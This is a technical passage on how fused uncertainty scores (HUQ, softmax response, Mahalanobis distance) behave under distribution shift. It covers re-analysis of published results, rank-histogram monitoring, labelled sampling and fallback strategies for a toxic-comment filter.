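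Those results may not carry over to a language model fine-tuned with a classification layer. Fine-tuning can pull its embeddings into class clusters, as it does with smaller transformers, and MD depends on such clusters. However, larger embeddings widen the gap in MD between training texts and new texts. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters has 4,096 dimensions instead of 768. With 10,000 training texts in two classes, the Gaussian formula given earlier predicts that the average MD of new texts will be 1.7 times that of the training texts, compared with 1.08 times for 768 dimensions. Held-out reference texts and shrinkage would therefore matter more.

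A model that classifies by following a prompt is a harder case because no fine-tuning has arranged its embeddings by class. Its label probabilities can still serve as the softmax score, but a team would have to embed labelled examples to get class centres. The team would then have to use the model's mistakes to check whether distance from those centres adds any information to the label probabilities.

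## When inputs shift away from the training data

In most of the tests so far, the training and test texts came from the same source. A toxicity filter in use also receives new slang, new topics and sometimes new languages. Distribution shift is the difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use.

A fused score may help detect shifted inputs, because the density score measures unfamiliarity directly. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) gives some support for this. It treats AG News, a collection of news texts, as familiar and four other text collections as unfamiliar, and HUQ was one of the two best methods at telling them apart. But if most of the traffic has shifted, knowing that it is unfamiliar does not help a team choose which 5% to review.

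Selective classifiers tend to get worse at ranking correct predictions above mistakes as inputs shift further from the training data. Rabanser compared their accuracy at each coverage level with the best accuracy a perfect ranking could reach. The gap widened as points in the two-moons dataset were sheared, rotated or moved further, and as corruption made test images less like the training images.

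### HUQ's own failure analysis

Vazhentsev and colleagues suspected a shift between training and test data on the datasets where HUQ barely improved on the methods it combines. They fitted a logistic regression, the discriminator, to tell training texts from test texts using ELECTRA's embeddings. If the two sets are alike, the discriminator should fail to separate them. They compared its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with HUQ's gain over the better of SR and DDU.

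The table adds the ratio of DDU's AUC-RC to SR's, where a value above 1 means SR ranked the mistakes better. It also adds the share of embeddings that come from test texts, assuming the discriminator used the same samples as the main experiments.

| Dataset | Discriminator F1 | Gain of HUQ with DDU | DDU's AUC-RC ÷ SR's | Test texts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.00 | 11.0% | 1.07 | 9% |
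| SST-5 | 0.00 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 11% |
| ParaDetox | 0.02 | 4.6% | 0.56 | 33% |
| 20 News Groups | 0.08 | 7.2% | 0.92 | 40% |
| Twitter | 0.35 | 1.9% | 1.03 | not listed |
| ImplicitHate | 0.66 | 0.02% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Jigsaw | 0.69 | 1.8% | 1.52 | 50% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.75 | 0.3% | 1.33 | 59% |

The four datasets with the lowest F1 have the four largest gains. The paper gives the rank correlation between F1 and gain as 0.8, but it should be negative because higher F1 went with smaller gains, and recomputing it from the table gives about −0.8. Two of the printed gains also look slightly wrong. The paper's AUC-RC values imply 0.2% on ImplicitHate and 0.4% on Amazon, which leaves the order of the gains unchanged. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that HUQ is unlikely to improve on its component scores when the shift is large.

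The pattern is much weaker with the other density scores. With the same F1 values and the ELECTRA results, the rank correlation is about −0.3 for HUQ with MD and −0.2 for HUQ with RDE. With only eight datasets, neither is distinguishable from chance. HUQ with MD gained 5.9% on Jigsaw, where the discriminator did well, and 3.8% on ToxiGen, where the discriminator failed completely.

### Do density scores already handle the shifted texts?

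The paper's explanation is that, under shift, most mistakes occur on out-of-distribution inputs. Density scores already flag these, so adding SR helps little.

SR beat DDU on all four datasets with a discriminator F1 of 0.35 or more, where DDU should have done better if that were right. DDU's AUC-RC, where lower is better, was 52% higher than SR's on Jigsaw and 33% higher on the Amazon reviews. DDU beat SR only on ParaDetox and 20 News Groups, where the discriminator could hardly tell the two sets apart.

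Elsewhere in the paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that density scores do badly on datasets such as Jigsaw and Amazon because most of the mistakes there come from ambiguity. This fits the results better. Fusion gains little on these datasets because DDU provides little information that SR lacks, the reverse of the explanation based on shift.

A shift does not always make texts unfamiliar. The Twitter dataset had no test set, so the team built one from posts on which annotators disagreed strongly. These posts differ from the training posts mainly in being more ambiguous, which is the kind of difficulty SR should detect. With ELECTRA, SR beat all three density scores on this test set.

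### What the discriminator may have measured

The F1 values may reflect sample sizes more than shift. The paper does not mention this possibility, but it follows from the listed sample sizes. If a share t of the embeddings come from test texts, a discriminator that labels every embedding "test" has a precision of t and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2t/(1 + t).

The Amazon comparison used about 20,700 sampled training texts and 29,600 test texts. Labeling every text "test" would give an F1 of 0.74, and the reported F1 is 0.75. The Jigsaw and ImplicitHate samples have equal numbers of training and test texts, so labeling every text "test" would give 0.67. The reported values are 0.69 for Jigsaw and 0.66 for ImplicitHate.

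The low F1 values are also consistent with a logistic regression that finds no useful difference between training and test texts, since it would then tend to predict the larger class. On ToxiGen, SST-5, ParaDetox and 20 News Groups, most texts are training texts, so the discriminator would label nearly every text "training" and its F1 for test texts would be close to 0. Across the seven datasets with known sizes, F1 rises with the share of test texts, apart from the tie between ImplicitHate and Jigsaw.

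The datasets may still have some shift. With equal samples, a discriminator that guessed at random would have an F1 of 0.5, so 0.69 and 0.66 could reflect a real difference, but the F1 values alone don't show whether shift or sample size explains them. The team also drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, in which some test texts from ImplicitHate and Twitter lie in regions without training texts.

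A team repeating the analysis can avoid the problem by measuring AUROC, which is 0.5 for an uninformative discriminator regardless of the sample sizes. The team should also compare the new texts with held-out texts rather than training texts, because fine-tuning alone can make the training texts' embeddings recognisable.

*Conformal C2ST* (2025) describes a more sensitive test, which ranks the discriminator's score for each new example among its scores for a calibration sample from the original source. If the two sources are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Even a weak discriminator can reveal a shift this way, because many small displacements in rank add up.

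### Sentence complexity in new domains and languages

Khallaf and Sharoff tested fusion under shift more directly. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT to label sentences as simple or complex, using the Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian parts of ReadMe++, a collection graded by reading level. They tested it on sentences from Wikipedia and Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and on Simplext, a set of Spanish news sentences and their simplified versions. The English and French test sentences differ from the training data only in domain, while the Catalan and Spanish ones also differ in language.

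The classifier's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, fell from 0.83 on ReadMe++ to 0.68 on the encyclopedia texts and 0.67 on Simplext.

Within ReadMe++, the fused score, HUQ with MD, ranked errors well over the full range of coverage. Its normalised AUC-RC was 0.47 in English and 0.63 in French, compared with 0.31 and 0.26 for SR. These averages over five folds are imprecise, with standard deviations from 0.16 to 0.37.

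The next table shows how many percentage points macro F1 rose when the system rejected the most uncertain 15% of predictions. The dropout column gives SR computed from class probabilities averaged over 20 passes.

| Test texts | SR | MD | HUQ with MD | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReadMe++, English | 4.33 | 3.13 | 4.00 | 4.35 |
| ReadMe++, French | 4.67 | 3.79 | 4.16 | 4.25 |
| Encyclopedias, English | 2.56 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 4.64 |
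| Encyclopedias, French | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 2.85 |
| Encyclopedias, Spanish | 2.64 | 2.45 | 2.48 | 2.98 |
| Encyclopedias, Catalan | −0.13 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 2.61 |
| Simplext, Spanish | −0.16 | −3.13 | −2.28 | 2.78 |

On all five shifted sets, HUQ scored between SR and MD, so combining the two signals never beat using the better one alone. SR was the better signal on four of the sets. On the fifth, Catalan, rejecting by SR slightly lowered macro F1, while rejecting by MD raised it.

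The English and French results separate the effect of domain from that of language. In both languages, HUQ's gain fell by more than half when the sentences came from encyclopedias. The gain from dropout fell little, if at all, in English and by about a third in French. On the English encyclopedia sentences, about 53% of the predictions that dropout rejected were wrong, compared with 40% for HUQ. The classifier's overall error rate on those sentences was about 27%, estimated from the recalls and class sizes.

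The Simplext results are much less certain, because the set has 334 sentences and the standard deviations over folds are 6 to 8 points. Macro F1 can also fall when abstention removes more mistakes than random rejection would, because it gives both classes equal weight and so depends partly on which class loses correct predictions. About 38% of the predictions that HUQ rejected were wrong, compared with about 32% of all predictions.

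Dropout was the best of the four scores on every shifted set, but it takes 20 extra passes per text. Running these passes only for texts with a high density rank would reduce computation, though the experiments did not test this. If such texts made up 10% of traffic, the system would average three passes per text instead of 21.

Khallaf and Sharoff appear to use HUQ without its regions. They rank each text within the test data, so the ranks adjust to the shifted texts. The experiment therefore shows how well the fused score orders shifted texts, but not whether a threshold set before the shift would still work.

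The kind of shift made a large difference in a different task, question answering by language models. Stacey and colleagues tested HUQ-SATMD, which replaces MD with a predictor trained on Mahalanobis distances from several layers. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its normalised score was 0.59 when trained on a range of datasets that excluded the test dataset, but −0.14 when trained on a single other dataset of the same task. The model's own probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in both cases. The main results come from a single random seed, but when the team checked another predictor, its scores varied far too little between seeds to explain a drop of 0.73.

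### Stale ranks and the abstention rate

A shift can change how much text the system refers for review, even if the fused score still ranks mistakes fairly well. If the incoming texts change but the reference set does not, a density rank of 0.9 no longer means that a text is less familiar than 90% of current traffic.

On the earlier example site, a threshold of about 0.84 at α = 0.5 referred 1,000 of the 20,000 daily comments, as many as the moderators could read. The table shows what happens at this threshold if the comments change, assuming that the two ranks are independent and spread evenly over the ranges shown.

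| Incoming comments | Density ranks | Softmax ranks | Referred per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the reference set | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1,000 (5%) |
| Less familiar | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2,000 (10%) |
| Further out than every reference text | all 1 | 0 to 1 | about 6,300 (32%) |
| Further out, with confident labels | all 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |

In the third row, every density rank is at its maximum of 1, so a comment needs a softmax rank of only 0.68 to reach the threshold. The moderators would get more than six times as many comments as they can read.

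The last row shows a more dangerous case. The highest possible fused score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the filter publishes every comment even though they are all less familiar than anything in the reference set. The moderators would see an empty queue and might conclude that the filter was working well.

A larger α makes the rate less sensitive to density. At α = 0.9, where the original threshold is 0.905, the shift in the third row raises the referred share only to about 11%. But the filter would then depend more on SR, which may be overconfident on the new comments.

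A change in the abstention rate is a useful sign that inputs have shifted. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) formalizes this as a test that computes a bound on coverage. The bound should hold with high probability for data from the original source, so a violation is evidence of shift.

The referral rate can stay the same even when the inputs have changed. If every density rank were 1 and the softmax ranks ran from 0 to 0.72, the filter would still refer 5% of comments, because the lower softmax ranks would offset the higher density ranks. Ranking each day's comments against one another would also keep the rate at 5%, however much the comments or the classifier's accuracy had changed.

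### Histograms of fresh ranks

A team can detect these changes by plotting the density ranks and softmax ranks of recent inputs in two histograms. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), if new scores come from the same continuous distribution as the earlier ones, every rank is equally likely, so each histogram should be flat. The fused score needs its own comparison because a weighted sum of ranks is not spread evenly even when nothing has changed.

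Suppose the reference set has 10,000 held-out comments and the team plots 1,000 fresh ones. Each tenth of the scale should contain about 100 comments, with a standard deviation of about 10. If 150 comments have a density rank above 0.9, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tied scores can create false peaks, for example when many comments have an SR of exactly zero, so the code should order tied scores at random before plotting.

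The two histograms together suggest what has changed:

- If density ranks pile up near 1 and softmax ranks stay flat, the comments probably cover new topics or use a new style.
- If softmax ranks pile up near 1 and density ranks stay flat, the comments are familiar but more ambiguous, as in the Twitter test set.
- If density ranks pile up near 1 and softmax ranks near 0, the classifier is labelling unfamiliar comments confidently. This is the pattern behind the empty queue.

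A joint plot of the two ranks also helps, because a small group of comments in a new language can be hard to see in either histogram.

The reference set for these histograms should stay fixed. *When Your Model Stops Working* points out that adding new observations to the reference set gradually makes their ranks look evenly distributed again, so the histograms stop showing a shift that is still present. The abstention threshold, however, has to follow current traffic. The simplest solution is to keep two sets, a fixed one for monitoring and a recent one for setting the threshold.

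*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar design for classifiers that detect unsafe text. Its monitor stores a fixed set of scores and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A second detector compares embeddings from the penultimate layer. This also matters for HUQ because a shift can change the embeddings in ways that neither SR nor MD reveals.

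Frequent testing causes false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level would raise one about every 20 days. To reduce them, a team can use a stricter level, wait for several alarms in a row, or use a sequential test designed for continuous monitoring.

### A labelled sample

Histograms show that inputs have changed, but not whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. Longer comments might raise MD without affecting accuracy. Or users might start using a familiar word as an insult, which would change the correct labels but leave the scores much the same.

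*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that sequential tests based on ranks do not, in general, separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. In one set of simulations, only a small fraction of the tests detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Deciding whether a shift is harmful therefore requires labels.

Moderators normally label only the comments referred to them, so mistakes among the published comments stay hidden. The team should also send moderators a random sample of comments that the filter would publish.

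In an earlier example, the filter had a selective risk of 2.1% on held-out texts, with a 95% upper bound of 3.0%. Suppose moderators now label 300 published comments and find 15 mistakes, an observed selective risk of 5% with a 95% lower bound of about 3.1%. The error rate has almost certainly risen, so the team should change the filter instead of waiting for more data.

If labels arrive slowly, the team can reweight its old held-out texts to resemble current traffic. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends this method, called importance weighting, among other responses to shift. If comments about elections have tripled as a share of traffic, each held-out comment about elections counts three times when the team estimates selective risk. The method assumes that the error rate for each kind of comment has not changed, and it fails for languages or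 topics missing from the held-out texts.

### Falling back to one signal

If the labelled sample shows that one signal has stopped working, the team can set the fusion weight to 0 or 1 and use only the other. SR was usually the better fallback on the shifted sentences, but it failed on Catalan. Hybrid Back-Off, which relies on a model's own probability for unfamiliar inputs, would carry the same risk if a team adapted it to classifiers.

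The team should therefore compare SR alone, MD alone and the current fused score on recent labelled comments. The sample has to represent all the traffic. If moderators label all 1,000 referred comments and 300 of the 19,000 published ones, each published comment in the sample should count about 63 times in the AUC-RC calculation. Without these weights, the comparison would mostly reflect comments that were referred because of their fused scores.

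When the fusion weight changes, the threshold must change too. With SR alone, referring 5% of comments requires a threshold of 0.95 on the softmax rank, measured against recent traffic. If the team left the threshold at 0.84, the filter would refer about 3,200 comments a day instead of 1,000.

Sometimes neither signal ranks the new mistakes near the front of the queue. If the shift affects a recognisable group, such as comments in one language, the team can send the whole group to moderators and keep filtering the other comments as before. If the group is too large for moderators to review, dropout is worth testing on the labelled sample, given its results on the shifted sentences.

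The team can then use the labelled comments to retrain the classifier. Retraining changes the embeddings and class probabilities, so the team has to recompute the class centres, covariance matrix, reference scores, fusion weight and threshold. If it keeps the old reference scores, the ranks will be based on distances from two different embedding spaces, and the histograms will show a shift even if the comments haven't changed.
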